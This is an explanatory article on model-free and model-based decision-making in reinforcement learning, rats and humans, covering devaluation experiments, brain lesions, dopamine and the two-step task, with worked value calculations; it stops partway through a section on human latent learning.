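# Model-free and model-based decision systems in humans and animals, and what the distinction offers for designing artificial agents

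## What is the difference between model-free and model-based choice?

Model-free and model-based control are two ways for an agent (an animal, a person or a computer program) to choose what to do. A model-free agent takes the action that has brought the most reward in the past, without predicting what the action will lead to. A model-based agent predicts where each available action would lead and takes the one whose results it values most. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Since the 2000s, psychologists and neuroscientists have used them to explain why people and animals sometimes plan and sometimes act from habit. Designers of artificial agents have to choose between the two methods or combine them.

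A driver who has taken the same route home for years can follow it with almost no thought. But if the driver's partner has asked for toilet paper, the driver has to remember the errand and work out a different route that passes a shop. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) use this example in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They describe following the familiar route as quick and automatic, while planning is more flexible but takes a lot of computation.

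### Thorndike's cats and Tolman's rats

Both ideas are older than computers. In the late 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open with a simple movement, such as pulling a loop, and timed how long they took to get out on each trial. From such experiments he drew the law of effect, which he stated in 1911. A response followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens the connection. Wozniak (1999), in *Introduction to Animal Intelligence*, points out that earlier theorists of association had linked ideas with other ideas or with movements, whereas Thorndike linked a situation directly to an impulse to act. The outcome strengthens this connection but is not part of it, so a cat that has learned only in this way pulls the loop without any stored knowledge that pulling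 it leads to food.

Maze experiments soon gave evidence against the law of effect as a complete theory. In 1929 Blodgett ran two groups of rats through a maze. One group found food in the goal box from the beginning. The other found none at first and appeared to learn little, but rapidly caught up once food was added. These rats had evidently learned the layout without a reward to strengthen any response, which psychologists call latent learning. Edward Tolman, the psychologist most closely associated with such results, argued in 1948 that a rat can build a "cognitive map" of its surroundings and use it later, when it has a reason to go somewhere. With a map it could also take a route it had never used. Philosophers and psychologists often present Tolman's paper as his break with behaviourism, the programme that made observable behaviour the subject of psychology. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting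 Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes that history and reads Tolman's paper as part of a continuing argument among behaviourists.

Experiments in Tolman's tradition alter the maze in one of two ways (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017, *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*). Some change the value of a place, for instance by putting food where there was none. Others change which places connect, for instance by blocking a passage. An animal with a map can respond correctly to either change on its first attempt, provided it has learned of the change, whereas an animal with only Thorndike's connections must first travel the altered routes.

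Reinforcement learning grew partly out of this psychology and partly out of engineering. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) traces one of the field's central methods, temporal-difference learning, to the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which an animal learns only when something surprises it. On the engineering side, the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s how to compute the best course of action for a system whose responses are already known. Chris Watkins combined the two lines of work in 1989 with Q-learning, the model-free method described below.

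### The terms

Reinforcement learning divides an agent's experience into steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, s, which consists of whatever in its situation matters for the choice, such as its position in a maze. It takes an *action*, a, enters a new state, s′, and receives a *reward*, r, a number that scores the immediate outcome and is used for learning. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each state or outcome. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

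*Value* is the total future reward an agent can expect from a state or an action. An empty corridor gives no reward, but it has a high value if it leads to food. Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps later counts as 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, interprets γ in three ways. The agent may prefer earlier rewards, the task may have a 1 − γ chance of ending or changing at every step, or the discount may serve only to make learning more stable.

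A *world model* is the agent's representation of what follows from each action in each state. In the simplest case, it is a table of the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, together with the expected reward for each transition. Most of the theory assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

### Two routes to the same number

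Both kinds of control can work by estimating Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Once an agent has good estimates, it only needs to take the action with the highest Q. The two methods differ in how they get these estimates.

A model-free agent keeps a table of Q values and corrects one entry after each step it takes:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

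The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old entry. The agent has just received the reward r and reached the new state s′. a′ stands for any action available in s′, so max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value stored for an action in that state. r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate of what the original action was worth. Subtracting the old estimate gives the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward or value received and the one expected. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that the agent corrects in each update. The table doesn't record which state followed the action or what the reward consisted of. Some model-free agents store a policy directly instead of values and strengthen whatever actions turn out well, which is even closer to Thorndike's account.

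A model-based agent calculates the value from its world model:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Σ means a sum over every state s′ that could follow. For each s′, the agent adds the reward r that the model predicts on arrival to the discounted value of the best next action, then multiplies the result by the probability of reaching s′. The quantity in brackets is the same one the model-free agent used as its fresh estimate. The model-free agent samples it once by acting and moves its stored number a little towards that sample, whereas the model-based agent averages it over all possible next states without acting.

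The formula has Q on both sides, so the agent must first find the values at s′. It gets them by applying the same formula at s′, then at the states that could follow s′, and so on until the possible futures end or the agent stops looking. This procedure is called *forward search* when the agent does it at the moment of choice.

### Food on the left, water on the right

An agent at a junction can go left to food worth 10 or right to water worth 4. Either choice ends the trip, so there is no later value to add. After plenty of practice, a model-free agent has stored 10 for left and 4 for right. A model-based agent has stored where each path leads and what food and water are worth, and it calculates the same 10 and 4 from these. Both agents go left, so an observer who watched them for a month could not tell them apart.

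Suppose the food then becomes worthless, perhaps because the agent eats the same food somewhere else and falls ill. The model-based agent changes one entry, the reward for food, from 10 to 0. At the junction it calculates 1 × 0 = 0 for left and 1 × 4 = 4 for right, so it turns right on its first visit after the change. If a path is unreliable, the agent weights each possible reward by its probability and adds the results. For example, if left led to the food four times in five and otherwise to the water, its value would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 before the change and 0.8 after it.

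The model-free agent still has 10 stored for left, because its update alters only the entry for an action it has just taken, and it has taken no action at the junction since the food went bad. So it goes left and gets nothing. With α = 0.2 it corrects a fifth of the error, and the stored value drops from 10 to 8. Since 8 is still more than 4, it goes left again. Over the next three visits the value falls to 6.4, 5.12 and 4.10. The fifth unrewarded visit brings it to 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.28, below the water's value of 4, and on the sixth trip the agent turns right.

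The agent adapts even more slowly if one stretch of corridor separates the junction from the food. With no discounting, the first bad visit lowers the value stored for the corridor but not the value of turning left at the junction, because the corridor's value was still 10 when the agent entered it. The drop in value moves back one step per visit, and the agent now needs ten disappointing visits before it switches. A higher learning rate would reduce that number, and with α = 1 and no corridor, one visit would be enough. But an agent that corrects the whole error every time also abandons a good path after one unlucky trip, so it does poorly where rewards vary by chance.

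The model-free agent has a further problem if the food later recovers. It now goes right every time, so its value for left stays at 3.28 whatever the food is worth. It can discover the change only by sometimes taking an action that looks inferior, so designers of such agents usually build in a small rate of random exploration. The model-based agent only needs to learn that the food is good again, which it can do anywhere.

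### What each method costs

A model-based agent usually needs less experience than a model-free one. It learns what leads where from every step, including steps that bring no reward, and when the world changes, it has to correct its model in only one place. If a road closes, as Kool and colleagues note, the agent changes that part of its model and can then recalculate the value of every route that used the road. A model-free agent has to relearn the value of each of those routes by travelling them.

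Planning requires computation at the moment of choice. With four possible actions at each step, there are 4¹⁰ sequences of ten actions, a little over a million, and about a trillion sequences of twenty. A model-free agent in the same position compares four stored values. No planner searches every sequence in a large problem. A planner can instead look a few steps ahead and use stored values to estimate what follows, or follow a few promising sequences to the end and ignore the others. Either shortcut can miss the best plan.

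Jensen compared model-based and model-free agents in a small simulated grid. The agent started in one corner, gained 50 for reaching a goal at the other end of the same edge, and lost 100 if it stepped off the cliff between them. It lost 1 for every other step. The model-based agent found a good path in fewer attempts than the model-free one, but took far longer to complete the same hundred attempts. An animal with a predator close by does not have time for a long search, but the model-free agent's need for practice is the bigger problem when each mistake is dangerous or expensive.

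A planner also needs an accurate model. If its model is wrong about where the left path leads, it will misjudge that path however carefully it calculates. A model-free agent avoids this error because it chooses by stored values instead of a model. Those values can be the safer guide in a world that is stable but hard to predict.

### Dyna: practising on simulated experience

An agent can do its calculating before it has to choose. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a class of designs called Dyna, in which learning and planning form a single process that runs alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. The basic version goes through these steps:

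1. The agent takes an action in the real world and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It corrects its stored Q value with the model-free update.
3. It enters what happened in its world model: this action, in this state, gave that reward and led to that next state.
4. It picks at random a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the reward and next state in the model, and applies the same update as if it had just made the move. It repeats this as many times as it can before the next real step.

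The agent chooses the action with the highest stored value, as any model-free agent would, and differs only in how it obtained those values.

Simulated updates can greatly reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. In one maze of 47 squares, with a reward only at the goal, an agent without simulated updates needed about 25 runs to get close to the best path. With five simulated updates per real step it needed about five runs, and with fifty about three. Without simulation, as in the corridor example, each run extends what the agent has learned about the goal back by only one square. With simulation, the agent can update its value estimates along most of the route while it is still wandering near the start.

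At the junction, a Dyna agent's choice would depend on whether it had time to simulate trips beforehand. Suppose its model lists the food's value as a separate entry, and that entry has just dropped to 0. Five simulated trips down the left path lower the stored value to 3.28, which is enough to make the agent turn right on its first real visit, as a planner would. If it simulates left and right equally often, it will need about ten trips in all. If it reaches the junction immediately after the bad meal, with no time to simulate, it goes left. Russek and colleagues make the general point that, with enough simulated updates between real steps, the stored values become comparable to those of an agent that plans directly.

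Many Dyna-style agents store and replay past steps without an explicit model of probabilities, and it is debatable whether such a record counts as a world model. The difference matters in practice at the junction, because an agent that replays old trips to the food also replays the old reward of 10, which reinforces its mistake.

Simulated practice can also entrench an error. In another maze, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps while the old one stayed open. The basic Dyna agent never found the shorter path because its model still had a wall there, so every simulated update favored the longer one. Another version, which added a small bonus in simulation for actions it had not tried for a long time, found the shortcut.

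### The successor representation: storing where, apart from how good

Peter Dayan proposed a different compromise in 1993. An ordinary stored value mixes two facts, where the agent is likely to go and how rewarding those places are. The successor representation stores them separately. For every pair of states it holds a number M(s,s′), the number of times the agent can expect to be in s′ in future if it starts from s and keeps to its present policy, with later visits discounted. A second list holds the reward R(s′) in each state. The value of a state is then

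V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

which means multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results.

The agent learns M much as a model-free agent learns values. After moving from s to s′ it corrects its entry for every state x:

M(s,x) ← M(s,x) + α[1(s=x) + γM(s′,x) − M(s,x)]

The term 1(s=x) equals 1 if x is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise. The rest has the same form as the model-free update, with visits in place of rewards. After moving from s to s′, the agent should now expect from s the visits it already expects from s′. The update requires no search. This is much of the design's appeal to Russek and colleagues, because it suggests how brain circuits suited to model-free learning might produce some of the flexibility of planning. However, the design uses more memory, since a maze of 47 squares needs only 47 state values but 2,209 entries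 in M.

With no discounting, the agent has stored that the left path from the junction leads to one visit to the food and none to the water, and that the right path leads to one visit to the water and none to the food. The left path is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. If the food becomes worthless, R(food) drops to 0 and so does the value of the left path, so the agent goes right at once, without looking beyond the next step.

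If the food and water change places, however, the agent's stored visits still link the left path to the food's old location, and it can correct them only by walking the paths again. It therefore adapts at once when the value of a place changes, but slowly when routes change. It should cope with the latent learning in Tolman's experiments but fail at the detours. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) reports that the representation accounts for Tolman's results on latent learning. People showed a somewhat similar pattern in a simple sequential task run by Momennejad and colleagues, which Jensen cites, adjusting more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

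A less obvious weakness is that the successor representation's predictions assume the agent keeps to its present policy. Suppose the agent stands outside the maze and can either take a crumb worth 3 or go in to the junction. While the food was good it always turned left there, so its stored prediction from the junction is one visit to the food and none to the water. Once the food is worthless, the agent values the junction at 0 and takes the crumb. A planner would go in, turn right and collect 4. In Jensen's simulations, an agent that had learned to go right at the start of a maze failed in the same way. It kept going right after a large reward appeared in a corner on the left that its old policy seldom reached. Russek and colleagues propose either recomputing the expected visits from a one-step world model at the moment of choice, or updating them between choices by replaying experience,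 as Dyna does. Both repairs bring back some of the computation that the successor representation was meant to save.

### Algorithms and habits

"Model-free" describes an algorithm, while "habit" describes behaviour. Psychologists define a habit as an action that a situation triggers and that continues even when its outcome is no longer wanted. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action leads to and currently wanting that outcome. To tell the two apart, psychologists use outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unattractive and then check whether the animal still works for it. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that model-free learning produces habits and model-based planning produces goal-directed action. Kool and colleagues call this proposal a central tenet of the modern theory.

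The idea that habits are model-free and goal-directed actions are model-based is natural, but it is still a hypothesis. The model-free agent that went to the worthless food five times behaved as if by habit. But a Dyna agent, which has a world model, would have done the same on its first visit if it had no time to rehearse. An agent using the successor representation would have passed the devaluation test without any forward search.

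## What shows that animals use both kinds of control?

Most of the evidence comes from outcome devaluation experiments on rats that press a lever for food. A rat that keeps pressing after it stops wanting the food behaves like the model-free agent at the junction.

### The devaluation experiment, step by step

The experiment has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for a particular food, such as sucrose pellets.
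2. The experimenter takes the lever away, lets the rat eat the same pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, a salt that makes it feel ill. After a few such pairings the rat refuses the pellets. Some experimenters instead let the rat eat its fill of the food just before the test, which puts it off that food more than others.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it now delivers nothing. The experimenter counts the presses and compares them with those of rats that still like the food.

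The lever is absent in the second stage because illness after a press could directly weaken the habit of pressing, as Thorndike's law of effect predicts. Without the lever, the rat learns only that the pellets are nasty. To press less in the test, it has to combine this with its earlier learning that pressing brings pellets.

The test has to be unrewarded for a similar reason. If pressing still produced pellets, every unpleasant mouthful would lower the value stored for pressing, and a purely model-free rat would slow down too. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes a 1980 experiment in which Christopher Adams gave rats an aversion to the pellets they had worked for. In the unrewarded test, they pressed as much as rats without the aversion, but they pressed less once pressing delivered pellets again. A rewarded test alone would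 have made these rats look goal-directed. Experimenters still run a rewarded test afterwards to confirm that the aversion took hold.

The first clear evidence of goal-directed pressing came a year later, in Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their rats earned one food by pressing and received another food free. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the other to the free food. Since both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food from the experiment, a general loss of appetite could not explain a difference between them. In the unrewarded test, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. The result was the same whether the two foods came on separate days or alternated within a session, and later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. These rats must have stored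 something about which food the lever produced, because a simple association between lever and pressing does not include that information.

It is less clear how a rat learns that a food has lost its value. In the early 1990s, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that rats that had been made ill once after drinking sucrose kept pressing a lever for it, unless they had tasted it again before the test. Apparently the rats had to taste the sucrose again to discover that they now disliked it. However, Robert Rescorla found that rats responded less even without a second taste.

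Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, offered a way to reconcile these results. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sucrose, with the order reversed for half of them. Half the rats received the lithium injection immediately after the sucrose session, and the others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. During that session, both groups performed each action about six times a minute. In the unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second.

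Balleine and colleagues concluded that the action closest to the food depends partly on Pavlovian learning, in which signals of food trigger behaviour directly, regardless of what the animal knows about the results of its actions. A drop in responding after devaluation therefore does not always show that the animal predicted the result of its action. The drop is better evidence of prediction when the action comes some steps before the food, as lever pressing usually does.

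### Longer training and habit

In 1982, Adams tested the effect of practice by training rats to press a lever for food. Every press was rewarded, and some rats earned food 100 times and others 500 times. He then gave half of each group an aversion to the food and tested all the rats without rewards. The aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 rewards but not in those that had earned 500. When food returned, the rats with an aversion pressed less in both training groups, so the heavily trained rats had learned to dislike the food but did not use that knowledge during the unrewarded test.

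Adams's further experiments suggest that something other than repetition made the rats insensitive to devaluation. He trained some rats to press about as often as the 500-reward group while earning only 100 rewards. They stayed sensitive to devaluation if the training took two days, but lost that sensitivity if it took ten. Other rats earned only a small part of their sucrose by pressing and received the rest free, with the lever withdrawn. They also became insensitive, although they had far fewer chances to connect pressing with sucrose than rats that earned all of it.

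Whether a rat stays sensitive to devaluation also depends on the rule for which presses earn food. On a ratio schedule the rat has to make a certain number of presses, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it, so faster pressing gains little. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues found that rats trained on ratio schedules remained sensitive to devaluation and rats trained on interval schedules did not. The difference persisted when the experimenters matched the groups for the chance that a press would be rewarded, or for the time between rewards. Dickinson proposes that habit takes over when an animal no longer notices a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. Nelson's experiments fit this account. Rats became insensitive to devaluation as their rate of pressing settled down,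 and heavily trained rats became sensitive again when Nelson changed the schedule or the size of the reward.

Another kind of test changes what the action does without changing the food. In a 1998 experiment, rats first earned food either 120 or 360 times on each of two levers. They then received free sucrose, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training learned not to press that lever, while those with more training kept pressing it.

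Long practice does not always produce habits. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla trained rats for a long time on several actions and foods, and the rats remained sensitive to devaluation. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports the same for 44 rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions, although individual rats changed in different directions as training went on. Insensitivity can also appear very early. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, signaling the rats to press. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but not after six.

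The same animal can be sensitive to devaluation in one action and insensitive in another. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* found that long training made the lever pressing of mice insensitive to devaluation, but the mice still licked less and checked the food tray less often after devaluation. So the whole animal does not switch from planning to habit.

### Lesions that separate the two behaviours

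If habits and goal-directed actions depend on different brain circuits, damage to one circuit should leave the other behaviour intact. In 2003, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau tested this on two neighbouring parts of the rat's frontal lobe, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex. Before training, they destroyed one of these areas in some rats and performed sham surgery on others. Each rat then learned to press a lever in two boxes, earning about 500 rewards of one food in the first and 50 of another food in the second. By the end of training, the rats pressed about 15 times a minute in the first box and 8 in the second, and the lesions did not affect these rates.

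The experimenters then let each rat eat its fill of one of the foods and tested it in both boxes without reward. The results differed by lesion:

| Rats | After 50 rewards | After 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | Goal-directed | Habitual |
| Prelimbic lesion | Habitual | Habitual |
| Infralimbic lesion | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage in one place removes the first ability and spares the second, and damage in another place does the reverse. It is stronger evidence than a single dissociation. The infralimbic lesion preserved goal-directed action in the condition where healthy rats had lost it, which counts against the idea that goal-directed action is just harder and that almost any brain damage would disrupt it. The prelimbic lesion alone could not have excluded that explanation.

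Henry Yin and colleagues found a similar split in the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that receives signals from most of the cortex. In 2004 they trained rats on interval schedules long enough to produce habits. Rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, still pressed less for devalued sucrose, but healthy rats and rats with damage to the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, did not. In 2005 the group showed that damage to the back of the dorsomedial striatum made pressing habitual, whether it occurred before or after training. These rats ignored both devaluation and changes in whether pressing produced the food.

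A 2025 rat study, *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, found that inflammation in the dorsomedial striatum made control excessively goal-directed. The study attributes this to disrupted astrocytes, cells that support neurons. The finding adds to the evidence that the dorsomedial striatum matters for goal-directed action, but it also means that disturbing a region may not have the same effect as destroying it.

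The double dissociation is evidence that healthy rats have at least partly separate circuits for the two behaviours, but it doesn't show that each region contains a complete system. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* points out that the infralimbic cortex has no known direct connection to the dorsolateral striatum, so if these two "habit" areas influence each other, they must do so indirectly. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, a French thesis that used temporary inactivation instead of permanent damage, found that the prelimbic cortex has a crucial but transient role in acquiring goal-directed responding.

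When Coutureau and Killcross silenced the infralimbic cortex in heavily trained rats, goal-directed control returned, so the rats must still have known what the lever produced. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) found that silencing the region only at the moment of pressing made mice with established habits sensitive again to whether pressing earned anything. In these animals, habit seems to override goal-directed control rather than replace it.

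The behavioural effect also needs careful interpretation. Behaviour counts as goal-directed when rats press more for a food they still want than for a devalued one. *Investigating habits* notes that rats without a working infralimbic cortex pressed more than usual for the food they still wanted, rather than showing the drop in pressing for the devalued food that one might expect.

The biggest gap in the argument is the step from behaviours to algorithms. Daw, Niv and Dayan matched habit to model-free learning and goal-directed action to planning, but a devaluation test cannot confirm the match, because an agent with a successor representation can pass it without planning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, add that brain activity related to the two algorithms overlaps heavily, mostly in regions of the goal-directed circuit.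 They suggest that habits may not involve stored values at all.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best evidence that brains do something like model-free learning comes from recordings of single neurons. Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys that received juice, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of these neurons matches the reward prediction error. Written with the values of states instead of actions, the error is

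r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire in a burst. After many trials in which a light comes before the juice, the light raises the expected value from 0 to 1. The error is now 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light comes on and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives. The burst likewise moves from the juice to the light. If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons briefly fire below their normal rate when it was due.

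Subramanian and colleagues explain that dopamine neurons also send the signal to connections between the cortex and the striatum, where neuroscientists believe the brain stores and updates the values of actions.

For some time this made dopamine look like the teaching signal of the model-free system alone. But a single number for "better or worse than expected" does not specify what an animal will get, and later experiments linked dopamine to learning that as well. In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues taught rats that one neutral cue, A, led to another, B, with no food involved. They then presented a new cue, C, together with A, followed by B. Rats normally learn little about C in this situation, because A already predicts B. But when the experimenters activated dopamine neurons just as B began, the rats did learn that C led to B. After B had later come to predict food, the rats went to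 the food dispenser in response to C too. Suppressing the neurons prevented ordinary learning of links between cues.

This kind of link belongs in a world model rather than a table of values. In the same year, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in rats also responded when a drink's flavour changed but its value stayed the same.

Drug and anatomical studies also link dopamine to both kinds of control. In Nelson's experiments, repeated doses of amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, made rats form habits unusually early. Blocking D1 dopamine receptors reversed this effect, while blocking D2 receptors strengthened it. Yet *Subcortical Dopamine and Cognition in Schizophrenia* describes dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum as essential for the learning behind goal-directed action. The recordings are strong evidence that the brain learns from prediction errors, but both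 kinds of control could use those errors.

### Rats on the two-step task

A two-step task provides hundreds of informative choices per animal, whereas a devaluation experiment provides only one or two short tests. The choices are informative because a reward that follows an unusual transition tends to lead a model-free learner and a planner to choose differently on the next trial. Psychologists designed the task for people, and two laboratories have adapted it for rats.

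Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody published one version of the task in 2017. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes how a trial works. The rat pokes its nose into a central port and then chooses between two side ports. One choice opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right outcome port 20% of the time, and the other choice reverses these probabilities. A sound signals which outcome port is open, and the rat pokes its nose into it. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap without warning.

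Suppose the rat makes the choice that usually opens the left port, but the right port opens and gives water. A model-free rat becomes more likely to repeat its choice, while a model-based rat becomes more likely to switch, because the other choice is more likely to open the right port.

According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, trained rats behaved like planners and showed little sign of the model-free pattern that people show on similar tasks. The rats planned less when the experimenters silenced either the dorsal hippocampus, which rats also use to find their way, or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The experimenters suggested that the rats' much longer training might explain why they differed from people.

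This is surprising because long training produced habits in the lever-press experiments. One likely reason is that the best choice kept changing, so no fixed response stayed good for long. Another possibility is that the rats had learned a rule that resembles planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan warned in 2015 that a practised subject could learn, for instance, to choose left whenever water last came from the left outcome port. Such a rule produces the same choices as planning but requires no predictions. The effect of silencing the hippocampus makes planning more plausible, but a rat might also need the hippocampus to use the rule.

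Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, built the task as a maze. The rat turned left or right and reached a second junction, where a sound and a picture signaled which of two situations it was in. Each direction led to its usual situation 80% of the time and to the other situation 20% of the time. The rat then turned left or right again and waited for food. The four possible waits started between 1 and 30 seconds and drifted during the session, so the rat had to keep track of which was shortest. Seven rats ran 26,481 laps in 357 sessions.

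Hasz and Redish fitted three models to these choices: a model-free learner, a planner and a fixed mixture of both. They compared the models using a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where a difference of more than 7 counts as considerable. The planner scored 94 points better than the model-free learner, and the mixture scored 69 points better than the planner. Planning had a weight of about 0.65 in the mixture. So these rats still planned a good deal after about fifty sessions each, but planning alone did not account for their choices. Hasz and Redish compared only these three models, though, and the rats waited on average just 3.3 seconds less than they would have by choosing at random, so a lot of their behaviour had little to do with either kind of learning.

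Hasz and Redish also watched the rats decide in the maze. Rats sometimes stop at a junction and look back and forth along the paths. When they do, cells in the hippocampus that normally signal the animal's own position can represent other places. At the first junction, the rats looked back and forth mostly in the first ten laps of a session. They did so less as they repeated the same pair of turns, and their paths became more uniform. At the second junction, repetition made no difference, and the rats paused more often only when the first turn had led to the unusual situation.

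## What shows that people use both kinds of control?

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the original two-step task, which is still the main source of evidence that people combine planning with model-free learning. Seventeen adults played 201 trials of the task for money in a brain scanner.

### One trial of the two-step task

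Each trial has three steps:

1. The screen shows two Tibetan characters, here called A and B, which mean nothing to the player. The player has two seconds to choose one.
2. The choice leads to one of two new pairs of options, a pink pair or a blue pair. A leads to the pink pair 70% of the time and to the blue pair 30% of the time. For B the odds are the other way round.
3. The player picks one of the two options in that pair and wins either a coin or nothing.

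Each of the four final options has its own chance of winning, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so players have to keep learning. The odds of reaching each pair never change. The players knew both facts before they started. They also knew that each character led mainly to one pair, but had to find out which.

As with the rats, the revealing trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the best option in each pair is worth 0.50, which makes A and B worth 0.50 as well. The player chooses A, gets the blue pair against the odds, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, a win of 1 where the player expected 0.50 raises the value of the blue pair by 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, to 0.60. A planner then recalculates both first-stage options:

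A: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57

A has gained 0.03 and B has gained 0.07, although the player chose A. The planner now favours B, because B leads to the blue pair more often. A model-free learner that credits the win directly to its first choice raises A from 0.50 to 0.60, leaves B at 0.50, and so favours A.

A loss after a rare transition has the opposite effect. The blue pair drops to 0.40, so the planner values A at 0.47 and B at 0.43 and tends to stay with A, while the model-free learner lowers A to 0.40 and tends to switch. After a common transition the two learners agree:

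| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats |

Real choices are partly random, so these are only tendencies, which researchers measure by how often people repeat their first choice. A main effect of reward, where winning makes repetition more likely after either kind of transition, is the sign of model-free learning. If a rare transition reverses the effect of winning, reward and transition interact, which is the sign of planning.

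### What the 17 players did

The players showed signs of both kinds of control. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice (p < 0.00000001), but the effect also depended on the transition (p < 0.00005), which would not happen in a learner that ignores transitions. Players differed considerably, with a clearly positive reward effect in 14 of the 17, a clearly positive interaction between reward and transition in 10, and both in 7.

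Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid learner, which blends the two kinds of value:

Q = w × Q(planner) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The hybrid fit the players' choices better than either learner alone. The median weight was 39% for planning and 61% for model-free learning, and the middle half of the players had planning weights between 29% and 59%. In the example above, a player with the median weights would value A at 0.39 × 0.53 + 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.573 and B at 0.527, and so would lean towards repeating A. The player would lean towards B only if the planning weight exceeded about 71%. These weights describe the blend that best fits the choices, not the share of trials on which people planned.

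The brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions. This was surprising because activity there rises and falls with the reward prediction error, and most researchers took it for a purely model-free signal. Such a signal would not have depended on the transition structure, even in people whose choices took account of it. In people whose choices showed more planning, activity in the right ventral striatum also reflected model-based predictions more strongly.

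Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain may use a planner's predictions to train its stored values, much as Dyna does. The two kinds of control would then exchange information long before they compete over a choice. Some later theories don't divide control into two systems at all. But the scans also allow a less radical interpretation. They measure blood oxygen, which reflects both dopamine and input from the cortex, so the model-free and model-based parts of the signal could have different sources in the same place.

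### Learning the layout before any reward

A year earlier, *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) reported a human version of the latent learning experiments. Eighteen people explored a small decision tree made of abstract pictures. Pressing a left or right button led to one of two further pictures, with 70/30 odds, and another press led to one of three final pictures. The first session had 80 trials and no rewards. The screen showed people which button to press, so they could learn only where each press tended to lead. They then learned that the final pictures were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and in the second session they chose freely.

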